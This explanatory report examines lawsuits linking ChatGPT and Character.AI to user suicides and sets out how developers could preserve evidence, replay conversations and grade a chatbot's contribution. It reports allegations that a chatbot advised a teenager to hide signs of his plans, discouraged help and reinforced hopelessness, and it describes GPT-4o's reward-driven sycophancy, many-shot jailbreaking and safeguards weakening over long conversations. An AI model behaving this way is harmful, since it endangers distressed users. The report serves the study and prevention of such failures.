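# How AI developers should respond when a chatbot is linked to a user's self-harm or suicide

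## Deaths linked to chatbots and the decisions they force on developers

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Character Technologies' Character.AI answer messages in human-sounding language. People use them for schoolwork and office work, but also for company and to discuss things they have told nobody else, including thoughts of suicide. Since October 2024, families have sued the makers of both products over the deaths of relatives, alleging that a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to steer the person towards help. No court has yet decided whether such an allegation is true, and a developer that learns of a death has to act long before a court rules.

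An incident is an event in which a chatbot's behaviour may have contributed to a person's self-harm or death. Contribution means that the behaviour made the harm more likely or worse, whether or not it was the main cause. The definition of an incident includes "may" because a developer has to preserve records, answer a family and consider changing the product while it still does not know whether the behaviour contributed at all.

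### From one family's suit to a coordinated proceeding

Sewell Setzer III, a boy in Florida, began using Character.AI in 2023, shortly after he turned 14, according to the complaint as reported in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. The app lets users talk with invented characters, some premade and some built by other users. His mother, Megan Garcia, says in ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides* that he left the basketball team that year, his grades fell and he kept to his room, and that the family found him a tutor and a therapist. He died by suicide in February 2024. Garcia says she discovered his relationship with a chatbot modelled on a character from *Game of Thrones* only after his death.

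Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google in October 2024. Her central allegation was that the chatbot drew her son into an emotionally and sexually abusive relationship that led to his death (Associated Press, 2026). In *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), she told a Senate subcommittee that the platform had no way to notify an adult when her son confided suicidal thoughts.

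The case produced one substantive ruling, in May 2025, when Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go forward. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about ideas expressed in it, and declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. The parties then settled. Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, a survey of court dockets published by an app maker, dates the agreement in principle to January 2026 and the final dismissal to 15 October 2026. The dismissal was "with prejudice", so Garcia cannot bring the same claims again. The settlement terms are not on the docket. Character Technologies had filed for bankruptcy three days before the dismissal. The Character.AI Team (2026), in *An Update on Character.ai*, said that the company was looking for a buyer and would wind the platform down if none came forward. The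 company that held the records of Setzer's conversations may therefore soon have a new owner or shut down.

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, filed a wrongful-death suit against OpenAI. They alleged that the company's systems had detected how serious his conversations were but had not ended them (Fortune, 2025). Seven more suits followed in November. According to Axios' *OpenAI faces seven more suits over safety, mental health*, these suits concern GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI built in memory, simulated empathy and excessive agreeableness to keep users engaged. Relatives of people who had died filed four of the seven suits, and people who allege that they suffered psychological harm themselves filed the other three.

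The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), dated 3 February, brought together twelve cases: eight from the original petition and four newer ones that joined before the ruling. In the coordinated proceeding (JCCP 5431), one San Francisco court handles the shared pretrial work, while each plaintiff keeps a separate suit. Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*, a notice from one of the plaintiffs' firms, lists Los Angeles, Alameda and San Diego among the counties where the cases began. OpenAI supported coordination. The Raines opposed it, and a likely reason is delay, since the order paused every included case until a coordination judge took over and barred new motions to compel evidence in the meantime.

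The number of cases in the proceeding has since almost tripled. By late July 2026 there were about two dozen, and plaintiffs' lawyers told the judge to expect 50 or more, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). The latest count, 33, comes from *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Focal News, 1 December 2026). Focal News is a small local outlet, but its number fits the trend Swift described.

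None of the 33 cases is known to have reached a verdict. Moen found no judgment of liability against any chatbot company, for a death or an injury, as of 25 October 2026. Five weeks later, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026) still described whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible as an open question. Much depends on whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service. If courts agree, the company would not face the strict liability that product makers face for defects, and the families would have to prove carelessness.

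Some litigation is taking place outside San Francisco. The Daily Journal reported that a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, had refused to halt a wrongful-death case against OpenAI in favour of the state proceeding. A failure-to-warn claim is an allegation that a maker did not tell users about a risk it knew or should have known about. Seeborg reasoned that such a claim depends on the particular risk, and that a company might know about a danger to others but not about self-harm, or the reverse. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI in October 2026.

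### How a chatbot's safeguards fit together

A safeguard is any part of the product meant to prevent harm. Consumer chatbots have several, and they do quite different jobs.

The innermost safeguard is the training of the model itself. Developers use examples and ratings to make the model more likely to decline certain requests and to point a distressed user towards help. Training doesn't guarantee these responses, and everything said earlier in a conversation can affect them. OpenAI, quoted in ABA Journal, has said that ChatGPT was "trained to direct people to seek professional help" and that its systems had at times not behaved as intended in sensitive situations. In a post published on the day of the Raine suit, the company added that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable in long ones. This weakness matters because people who confide in a chatbot for months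 have long exchanges with it.

Developers run classifiers alongside the model. These are automated systems that label messages or whole conversations, for instance as showing a risk of self-harm. A classifier typically produces a score, and the developer chooses the threshold that triggers a response. A low threshold catches more people in danger but also produces more false positives, wrongly flagging people such as a novelist working on a chapter or a nurse with a professional question. The label must trigger some further step to protect anyone.

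One such step is a crisis-line message, which shows the user a number to call or text. This is easy to provide and does little harm when the classifier is wrong, but the user can ignore it. The developer can also end the conversation, or restrict or suspend the account. Or the system can send the conversation to a trained person, who reads it in context and decides what to do. People are slower than software and cannot read everything, and human review reduces users' privacy. OpenAI, which other plaintiffs accuse of monitoring conversations too little, also faces a proposed class action over human review. Two ChatGPT users filed it in September 2026, alleging that outside companies' staff review millions of conversations without users' consent, as reported in Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

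Some safeguards rely on the company knowing, or correctly guessing, a user's age. Character.AI introduced a separate model for users under 18 that limits sensitive content, and a notice for adolescents who have spent more than an hour on the platform. OpenAI added parental controls.

After an incident, the developer needs to know which of these parts failed. The Raine complaint, as described in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), alleges that OpenAI could identify and stop dangerous conversations and flag messages for human review, and that it used such technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for self-harm. If that is right, OpenAI failed to act on what it could detect, and retraining the model would not fix that. The comparison with copyright is limited, however, because blocking a request for song lyrics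 does the user little harm, while cutting off someone in a suicidal crisis might leave that person with nobody to talk to. A developer could therefore have a decent reason to keep the conversation open, provided that it acted on the classifier's finding in some other way. Garcia's complaint about Character.AI concerns a different gap, since by her account there was no route from the conversation to an adult.

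### Why contribution is hard to establish

To show that a chatbot contributed to a death, someone has to compare what happened with what would have happened to the same person, in the same weeks, if the chatbot had behaved differently. Nobody can observe that alternative outcome. Suicide usually has several interacting causes, which may include illness, loss, conflict, isolation and access to means. People also seek out chatbots because they are in distress, so heavy use before a death could have made things worse, been a symptom of things getting worse, or both.

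The parties in the Raine case interpret the same conversations very differently. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI, in its answer to the suit, called the death a tragedy and denied that ChatGPT had caused it. The company pointed out that Raine had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both facts are relevant, but neither rules out the possibility that ChatGPT contributed to his death. A person who is already vulnerable can be more susceptible to a bad response, and a hundred good messages do not cancel the effect of other messages in the same conversation. However, harmful messages, even shocking ones, would not prove that the outcome would have been different without them.

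The plaintiffs' petition for coordination put ChatGPT's weekly users in the United States at 67.7 million in August 2025. Roughly 14 in every 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year, so a group of that size would lose about 9,500 people to suicide annually even if ChatGPT had no effect. Users differ from the general population, especially in age, so this figure is only a rough guide. But it means that recent chatbot use before a death is, on its own, very weak evidence that the chatbot contributed. If chatbots raised the risk by five per cent, there would still be nearly 500 additional deaths a year in that group, and a few dozen lawsuits could not show whether this was happening.

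The public record is also selective. Plaintiffs and companies each quote the messages that help their own case. Garcia testified that Character Technologies had claimed her son's last messages as trade secrets, which meant that her lawyers could read them but she could not. Settlements end cases before anyone tests the evidence in open court. Lawsuits also leave out people whom a chatbot talked out of a suicide attempt, because they have no reason to sue.

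Press releases need particular care. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced a suit over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, and said that he had no history of mental health problems and that a police investigation had found no family or emotional cause. This may be true, but the account comes from the family's lawyers, and the failure to find another cause does not establish that ChatGPT was one.

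### Research on harm and benefit

Studies could in principle correct for a selective record. So far they answer narrower questions than the one that families and developers are asking.

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That is about a million people a week, based on the 700 million weekly users cited in the plaintiffs' petition. The estimate relies on OpenAI's own detection methods and does not show whether the conversations helped or harmed those people.

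In *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment*, McBain and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. Clinicians had already graded the questions by risk. None of the chatbots directly answered the questions in the highest risk group, but in the middle of the range they did not reliably tell more dangerous questions from less dangerous ones. The models tested are now several generations old, and answers to single questions are weak evidence of how chatbots respond in months-long conversations like those in the lawsuits.

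The best evidence of benefit comes from products built for treatment. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz and colleagues (2025) gave about half of 210 adults a therapy chatbot called Therabot for four weeks and put the rest on a waiting list. Symptoms of depression and anxiety fell further among those with the chatbot. This is weak evidence about general-purpose assistants or companion apps, which were not designed as therapy. The evidence for companion apps is only suggestive. In *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, Maples and colleagues (2024) found that 30 of 1,006 students who used the app Replika reported that it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. These were existing users describing their own experience, with no comparison group, and the lawsuits have roughly the same weakness as evidence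 of harm.

Cause and effect are also hard to separate in the evidence of harm from everyday use. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) followed 981 people for four weeks and found that those who used a chatbot more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it by the end. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and conversation, but participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so loneliness may have led some of them to use it more.

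No trial of this size can measure an effect on suicide deaths. At the general American rate, researchers would have to follow about 70,000 people for a year to expect ten suicides. Trials can measure suicidal thoughts or the quality of a chatbot's responses, and a developer can reasonably act on those results. The plaintiffs go well beyond this evidence when they state in their petition that chatbots "can cause psychosis in unsuspecting users". A company would go just as far beyond it by citing the Therabot trial as proof that its own product is safe.

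### Incident reports, product warnings and alerts

A developer that has learned of a danger may need to tell someone. In public debate, people tend to confuse three ways of doing this, which have different recipients and drawbacks.

An incident report is a notice about one past incident, sent to a public authority or a shared database. It is useful because the recipient collects many such reports and can spot patterns that a single company would miss. An event counts as an incident if the chatbot *may* have contributed to it, so a developer can file a report while the cause is still in dispute.

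A product warning is a statement to all users, or to parents, about a known risk. It doesn't expose anyone's private conversations, but developers can't target it at the person who most needs it, and it may have little effect on someone already in crisis.

An alert is a message to a third person, such as a parent, a chosen contact or an emergency service, about a user who seems to be at risk. It is the only one of these measures that might interrupt an ongoing crisis. It also discloses something deeply private based on a judgement that may be wrong, and a mistaken alert can cause harm, for instance by revealing to an abusive parent what a child has confided.

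The Habib case contains more than one of these complaints. Focal News quotes his father as saying that his son would not have used ChatGPT had he known of a risk, which is a complaint about a missing product warning. The lawsuit also alleges that ChatGPT did not contact emergency services when the boy expressed suicidal thoughts, which is a complaint about a missing alert. A developer could add a warning without adding alerts, and neither would inform a regulator of the death, which would take an incident report. Complaints about missing alerts also arise in cases other than self-harm. Families of victims of the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, allege that OpenAI failed to report the shooter's conversations to the authorities, according to Michigan Public (2026).

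The tasks that follow an incident have a rough order, because most of them depend on an earlier one. The developer first establishes what its system did, and has to save the conversation and the safeguards' logs before routine deletion removes them. It then decides what to tell the family and the public, often when a lawsuit has already been filed or is clearly coming. Next it files incident reports, which cannot wait for a complete finding where the law sets a deadline. Once the developer has a reasonable idea of what went wrong, it can change the product, test whether the change works, and warn users about the risk that remains. Finally, it has to decide whether it has a duty to tell someone else when a future user is in danger, and how to run an alert system if it chooses to have one. Some steps may need to happen sooner. If a feature looks dangerous on the first day, the developer should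 switch it off that day and investigate afterwards.

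## Establishing what the system did

Someone outside the company usually connects a death to a chatbot. Adam Raine's parents searched his devices after he died in April 2025 and found months of conversations with ChatGPT. His father had thought of ChatGPT as a study aid, according to a New York Times report reposted in the AI Incident Database. The family sued four and a half months after the death. In the *First Amended Complaint*, their lawyers at Edelson PC argue that OpenAI's role would never have become known without the parents' search.

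### How reports arrive

Families often have the user's copy of the conversations, but they cannot see classifier scores or internal settings. Police may have the person's phone and the official findings on the death. In August 2025, police in Greenwich, Connecticut, said that Stein-Erik Soelberg had killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Fortune (2025) reported that her estate sued in December, alleging that ChatGPT had intensified his delusions about her. A developer that waited for the lawsuit before investigating would have started about four months after the police statement.

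Some incidents may never reach a court. Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former health policy analyst, died by suicide in early 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT. Her mother, Laura Reiley, made the case public in a newspaper essay. *ChatGPT will see you now* (2025), an article in the plaintiffs' lawyers' publication Advocate Magazine, reports that the family does not blame ChatGPT for the death. The case is still an incident, and a company that counted only lawsuits would miss it.

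Many complaints can also arrive at once. Five private plaintiffs sued OpenAI in the same week of October 2026 as the eight states. Bernard and Hendrix found long identical passages in the states' complaints, so anyone who receives such papers has to separate the facts about particular people from the shared argument.

Of these routes, only an internal flag can start an inquiry while the person is still alive. But a classifier processes only messages, so it can't show the developer whether a user has died or just stopped logging in. Someone also has to review the flag. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published after the Raine suit, described human review only for users who seemed to be planning to harm others. Under that process, a self-harm flag would not have led a person to review the conversation, however high its score.

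However a report comes in, it should go to one team that records when it arrived and can order that evidence be preserved without first having to prove anything.

### Preserving the evidence and limiting who reads it

The first step is to place a hold on the account, which suspends routine deletion of its data. In 2025, OpenAI said it erased chats within 30 days of a user deleting them, so some of the record may be gone by the time most families make contact. American courts expect a company to keep relevant evidence once it reasonably anticipates a lawsuit, but investigators need that evidence even when a lawsuit is unlikely.

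For part of 2025, OpenAI had to keep all ChatGPT output, including private chats that it would normally have deleted, under an order from Judge Ona Wang in the New York Times' copyright suit against the company. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data*, reported that Wang ended the duty for new chats on 9 October 2025, while logs already saved remained accessible. For some people who died in the middle of that year, OpenAI may therefore still hold conversations that would otherwise have been deleted. For later deaths, whether such conversations survive depends on how quickly the company issues its own hold. OpenAI kept everybody's output for months, so preserving one account is not much of a technical burden. It also avoids the privacy problems of blanket retention, whose end Willison welcomed as "a relief".

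Investigators need more than the transcript, because each reply depends on things the user never sees. The name "GPT-4o" covered several versions of the model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company had released five major updates to it in about a year, and that it tries out candidate models on small groups of users before launch. Someone could therefore have been talking to a version that most people never received. System instructions, the hidden text that a developer places ahead of every conversation, can change overnight. The memory feature feeds saved details about the user into later chats, and those details change, so investigators need its contents on each relevant date. A classifier score is hard to interpret without the threshold in force at the time and a record of what, if anything, the score triggered.

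The developer should also save the behaviour guidelines that applied on each date. In July 2022, OpenAI's guidelines required the chatbot to refuse conversations about self-harm. According to TIME, the company changed this in May 2024 to an instruction that the chatbot "should not change or quit the conversation", while forbidding it to encourage self-harm. The Raines' lawyers describe another revision on 12 February 2025, when OpenAI took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content and told the model to take extra care in risky situations. Raine used ChatGPT regularly from September 2024 until his death, so his conversations span that revision. If a harmful reply followed the guidelines, the guidelines were at fault, and training the model to follow them more closely would make things worse. If the reply broke them, the training or other safeguards failed. A model trained on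 a new guideline may reach users weeks after the guideline's date, so that date alone does not establish which version applied.

Very few people should read the full conversations, because they describe the dead person's most private thoughts, and often those of siblings and friends who never consented. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025), Judge Wang relied on two protections when she ordered OpenAI to hand over the logs in the copyright case: the removal of identifying details, and a protective order restricting what recipients could do with the data. Removing identifying details would not help much here, because anyone who has read the news could still recognize a teenager from his seven-month record. Developers therefore have to rely mainly on restricting access and use, with a short list of named readers, a log of who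 opens the file and when, an untouched original kept apart from the working copy, and a ban on using the material for training or marketing. Engineers who need only scores and version numbers can work without the text.

### Rebuilding the timeline: the Raine record

The investigator then builds a single timeline of the user's disclosures, the chatbot's replies, the scores, changes to the product, and events outside the chat that the family or police can date. The Raine complaint is the most detailed public attempt at such a reconstruction, but it was written to argue the plaintiffs' case.

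According to Edelson PC, Raine mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT's replies mentioned it 1,275 times. OpenAI's system flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with a score above 50 per cent and 23 above 90 per cent. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. ChatGPT's memory recorded that he was 16, and by March he was using the chatbot for nearly four hours a day. Yet an image he uploaded on the night he died, which the lawyers describe as plainly connected with his plans, scored zero for self-harm risk.

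The figure of 1,275 has been repeated most and is probably the least informative of these numbers. It counts mentions of suicide, whether the reply urges someone to call a suicide line or does harm. ChatGPT also writes long replies. Tuquero (2025), reporting for PolitiFact, described one message of about 30 words from Raine that drew a reply of 384. Given that difference in length, a ratio of six to one could arise even if the chatbot never raised the subject first. The important figures are how many replies pointed towards help, how many were neutral and how many made things worse, and somebody has to read the replies in context to find out.

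Partial counts of that kind exist, but they don't match. OpenAI counted more than 100 times that ChatGPT directed the teenager to crisis resources or trusted people. The family's lawyers gave The Washington Post data from his account, and Free Press Journal's *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT* reported from the resulting analysis that ChatGPT had issued 74 warnings against suicide and mentioned one method 243 times. The difference between 74 and more than 100 may only reflect different definitions, since a suggestion to talk to a relative might count in one tally and not the other. Neither side has published its rules for counting.

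The weekly flags are more useful, but they have to be compared with the total number of messages. The lawyers say that Raine went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April. If "chats" here means his messages, the system flagged roughly one message in a hundred at both the start and the end of the period. A safeguard that tracked the share of worrying messages would have shown almost no change, while one that counted them per person per week would have shown at least a sevenfold rise. This calculation is rough and uses figures for slightly different months, but it suggests that the choice of measure could decide whether a system detects a crisis.

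It is also unclear when the scores were generated. The complaint describes them as OpenAI's real-time monitoring, but it attributes the zero score to the company's Moderation API, a classifier that outside developers can also use. Anyone with a copy of the messages could therefore have produced such scores after the death. If OpenAI's systems generated the 377 flags at the time, the company had the warnings and did not act on them, but if lawyers generated them later, they are evidence that it could have had the warnings. OpenAI's internal logs would show which happened.

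Timestamps would also clear up smaller problems. The lawyers twice quote an exchange about how Raine's parents would feel. Their introduction places it five days before his death, but their detailed narrative places it in the early hours of 10 April, the day before he died. This may be a drafting error, but an investigator needs the correct date to establish how the last week developed and which safeguards were active at each point.

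OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says that the family's original complaint used "selective portions of his chats that require more context". It does not suggest that the quoted messages were false. OpenAI says the full transcripts show an earlier history of suicidal thoughts, which is hardly in dispute, because the complaint itself quotes Raine telling ChatGPT that he had felt suicidal since he was about 11. According to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025), OpenAI also says that he told the chatbot he had repeatedly reached out to people who ignored him. This may well be accurate, but it does not obviously help the company, because a user who reports that people have ignored his attempts to get help is giving a strong warning sign. The investigator should look next at how ChatGPT replied.

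The public cannot check that. OpenAI filed the transcripts under seal, and in December 2025 it said the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed and that it would follow the court's decision. The full conversations were still not public late that month, according to a Washington Post article quoted by Currier (2025). The coordinated proceeding will deal with shared discovery, the exchange of evidence between the parties, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). It has moved slowly, and the judge was still approving the plaintiffs' lead lawyers sixteen months after Raine's death, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

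The public record establishes that Raine had suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT, that he discussed them with it for months, and that it sometimes pointed him to help. Unless the quotations are false, ChatGPT also gave replies that OpenAI's guidelines prohibited. The record does not show what any flag triggered, which model versions he used, or what came between the quoted passages.

### Replaying the conversation

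A replay tests whether the system would do the same thing again. The investigator loads the same version of the model the user talked to, with the system instructions and saved memory it had then, gives it the real conversation up to a chosen point, and has it generate the next reply. Chatbots pick their words partly at random, so the investigator repeats this a hundred times to see whether the harmful reply was rare or typical.

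The more valuable runs change one thing at a time. The investigator can remove the memory, restore an earlier set of instructions, or cut the conversation down to its last message. If the harmful reply disappears without the memory, the memory probably contributed to it. The obvious experiment for the image that scored zero is to run the classifier on the image alone and then, if the classifier's design allows, with the surrounding messages.

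Replay only works if the developer has kept the old model, including any test version the user received. The developer also has to reproduce the input the model received for each reply, because products shorten or summarise long conversations. A replay can test each reply using the real conversation up to that point, but it cannot show how the conversation would have continued after a better reply. Once a reply differs from the original, the person's real next message no longer fits, and no engineering can recover what they would have written instead.

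### Why safeguards weaken as a conversation grows

Replaying the conversation at different lengths matters because, according to OpenAI's August 2025 post, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as an exchange grows. In the post's example, a chatbot correctly points to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent, but after many messages over a long period gives an answer that violates its safeguards. OpenAI did not explain why this happens, how often, or after how many messages.

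Researchers have found several mechanisms that could weaken a chatbot's safeguards over a long conversation. One is that a language model generates each reply from all the text before it, so earlier exchanges act as examples. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil and colleagues filled prompts with up to 256 invented exchanges in which an assistant complied with harmful requests. The more examples they included, the more often the model complied with a new request, and further safety training mainly raised the number of examples needed. Months of warm, agreeable replies may have a similar effect, even though a distressed user isn't attacking the system. They may make another agreeable reply the most likely continuation even when the subject has become dangerous.

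Chatbots can also follow their opening instructions less closely as a conversation goes on. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li et al., 2024) found that chatbots talking to each other drifted from their assigned instructions within eight rounds. It linked the drift to the models giving less weight to those instructions as the text grew longer. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban et al., 2025) compared 15 models on tasks such as coding and arithmetic. When users revealed a task bit by bit instead of all at once, performance fell by 39 per cent on average, mostly because the models became less reliable. None of these experiments was about suicide, and the models are now old, so the results show that such failures are possible but do not explain any particular death.

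A disclosure made in February may also drop out of the text that the model can use in April, or the user may open a new chat that does not contain it. OpenAI said in the same post that it was researching how to keep behaviour consistent across separate conversations. Classifiers can fail too, and the company acknowledged that harmful content had got through because a classifier underestimated its severity.

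Before attributing failures to any of these mechanisms, an investigator should rule out a constant failure rate as the explanation. If a chatbot always handles one dangerous message in a hundred badly, the chance of at least one bad reply over 377 such messages, the number flagged in the Raine case, is $1 - 0.99^{377}$, or about 98 per cent. (This assumes that the failures are independent, which they surely aren't.) Long conversations would therefore produce failures even if the chatbot's replies never got worse. To tell the two explanations apart, the developer has to measure the failure rate early and late in the same conversations. If the rate rises, the developer needs to improve how the chatbot handles long conversations. A constant rate of one per cent needs to be lowered throughout, because it is too high for people who send hundreds of such messages.

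Tests on single messages, such as the study by McBain and colleagues, miss both problems. O'Brien and Ortutay (2025), in *Parents suing OpenAI and Sam Altman allege ChatGPT coached their 16-year-old*, noted that the study's researchers listed the lack of back-and-forth conversation among its limitations. They also described a less formal exercise by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group whose researchers posed as 13-year-olds. ChatGPT typically gave warnings at first, then produced harmful material once the researchers said it was for a school project. If one extra sentence can change the response that much, a good score on opening messages is weak evidence of how a chatbot will respond hundreds of messages later.

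### Grading contribution

Once the developer has the timeline and the replays, it can judge how serious the system's conduct was. Drug-safety reviewers have long used standard categories for a similar problem. Under the World Health Organization's categories, reviewers rate the link between a medicine and a harmful event as certain, probable, possible or unlikely, with further labels for cases they cannot assess. Chatbot developers have no comparable standard, but a workable scale could look like this.

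| Grade | What the system did | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Merely present | The person used the chatbot, which missed no clear warning and gave no harmful reply | A confirmed match between person and account; the complete record, including any deleted chats |
| Missed a clear signal | The user disclosed danger, and neither the reply nor any other safeguard dealt with it | The message, its score, the threshold and any action taken; reviewers who find the signal clear without knowing the outcome |
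| Reinforced the danger | Replies endorsed or deepened hopelessness or a delusion | A pattern over many replies, not one clumsy sentence; replays showing whether it was typical |
| Discouraged help | Replies steered the user away from a person or service | The whole exchange, including signs that the user was thinking of contacting someone, and any replies that pointed the other way |
| Gave harmful assistance | Replies supplied information or practical help towards self-harm | The exact reply; what the user had already disclosed; official findings on whether the help played any part |

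An incident takes the highest grade that the evidence supports, and the file should list any others that apply. The grade covers only the system's conduct. Whether that conduct made the death more likely is a separate judgement, and the drug-safety labels would suffice for it. For example, if a chatbot gave seriously harmful assistance that the person never used, its conduct belongs in the top grade and the fault still needs fixing, even though a link to the death is unlikely. Missing a signal looks like milder conduct, but it counts as a contribution only if a better response would probably have reduced the danger, which is difficult to show.

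The allegations in the Raine case include conduct at every grade above the first. For example, the lawyers say that when Raine wrote that he wanted someone to find a sign of his plans and stop him, ChatGPT advised him to keep it out of sight. If the full transcript confirms that exchange, referrals to crisis lines elsewhere in it would not lower the grade, however many there were, though they would matter to the separate judgement about causation.

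Rottenberg's case is harder to classify. Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a woman who had recently travelled and climbed Kilimanjaro, and whose parents knew that she was anxious and sleeping badly. Reiley, quoted by Advocate Magazine, says ChatGPT helped her daughter build "a black box" that hid the severity of her distress, and helped her write suicide notes. A request for help with a suicide note is about as clear a signal as a system can receive, so if her account is right, the case is at least a missed signal. Only the transcript can show whether ChatGPT advised her to hide her distress or merely did not disclose it, and therefore whether the case belongs in a more serious category.

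### Who should judge

The product team understands the system best and can find a fault within hours. But it also built the system and may have approved the change that caused the harm. Its members should therefore establish the technical facts and answer questions about them, but they should not choose the grade.

A separate internal team has nearly the same access as the team that built the chatbot, and less at stake. Its independence depends partly on whether it reports to the executive responsible for user growth and whether it can finish a report that the legal department dislikes. Outside clinicians know far more about suicide than either team. They can tell an ordinary expression of misery from an urgent warning, while engineers will often mistake one for the other. But clinicians cannot check whether the company has given them the full log, and a company that picks and pays its own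 experts can choose ones who are likely to agree with it. In August 2025, OpenAI said that it was working with more than 90 physicians in over 30 countries, but advising on how a model should behave is a different job from judging whether it failed a particular person.

Expert reviewers are also prone to hindsight bias. In *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care* (1991), Caplan and colleagues asked 112 anaesthetists to assess case histories that were identical except for whether the patient's injury was temporary or permanent. The share of ratings that called the care appropriate was 31 percentage points lower when the injury was permanent. Similarly, a clinician who knows that a teenager died is likely to see clear warning signs in the chatbot transcript.

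The work is probably best divided. Engineers rebuild the record, and the separate team checks that it is complete. At least two outside clinicians then grade the key exchanges independently, without knowing the outcome, in a set that includes similar excerpts from users who came to no known harm. Hiding the outcome won't work for a widely reported death. The comparison excerpts also expose other users' conversations to more readers, so they need careful editing or consent. Where the clinicians disagree, the report should record each grade.

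### A published post-mortem: the GPT-4o sycophancy update

After an outage, software companies often write a post-mortem, a detailed account of what broke, why, and how it got past the checks. In May 2025, OpenAI published something close to one about a fault in ChatGPT's personality.

On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. OpenAI said the model flattered users, validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday 27 April, staff could tell something was wrong. They changed the system instructions late that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

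OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, mostly listed intended improvements. Its second, on 2 May, discussed the cause. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to reward agreement, and OpenAI believed that this signal and other changes, each of which had seemed beneficial by itself, had together weakened the main signal that limited sycophancy.

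It also explained why nobody had stopped the release. The standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. No test before launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company released it anyway because the numbers were positive, a decision it later called "the wrong call". In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Willison (2025), a software developer who had found the first explanation thin, compared the second to a good post-mortem of a service outage.

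The comparison is mostly fair. OpenAI gave dates, explained what it thought had caused the problem and where it was unsure, and admitted that people inside the company had overruled a warning. It did not publish measurements of how sycophantic the model had become, or report looking for users who had come to harm during those few days. Still, the account is far more useful than what the company wrote in August about long conversations, where it named a failure but did not explain the mechanism, give any measurements or say when it found out.

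The timeline also shows which model updates could not have contributed to a death. The Raine complaint quotes OpenAI's admission that an update had made GPT-4o "overly supportive but disingenuous". Raine died on 11 April, two weeks before OpenAI released that update. Earlier versions may have had a milder form of the same fault, since OpenAI acknowledged having discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", but an investigator would have to replay the versions he used to show this.

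## What to tell the family and the public, before and during a lawsuit

A developer usually has to speak about a death before it has finished investigating. Companies tend to make their first statement on the day they are sued or soon after, and the family, reporters and opposing lawyers may quote it for years.

### Six statements compared

In October 2024, the week Sewell Setzer's mother sued over his death, Character Technologies wrote on X that it was "heartbroken by the tragic loss of one of our users" and linked to a list of new safety features. TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations* noted that the linked announcement did not mention the death. A spokesperson declined to discuss pending litigation but promised better detection of rule-breaking messages and a notice about time spent on the app, according to Decrypt's *Character AI Imposes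 New Safety Rules* (2024).

On the day the Raines sued in August 2025, OpenAI offered condolences by email, Bloomberg Law reported, and published a post acknowledging that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. The post mentioned "recent heartbreaking cases" without naming anyone. The company's tone had changed by November, when it was answering the suit in court. It offered the Raines, by name, its "deepest sympathies" and said its response would include "difficult facts about Adam's mental health and life circumstances". In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published in February after the court had coordinated the cases, OpenAI asked the public to "reserve judgment".

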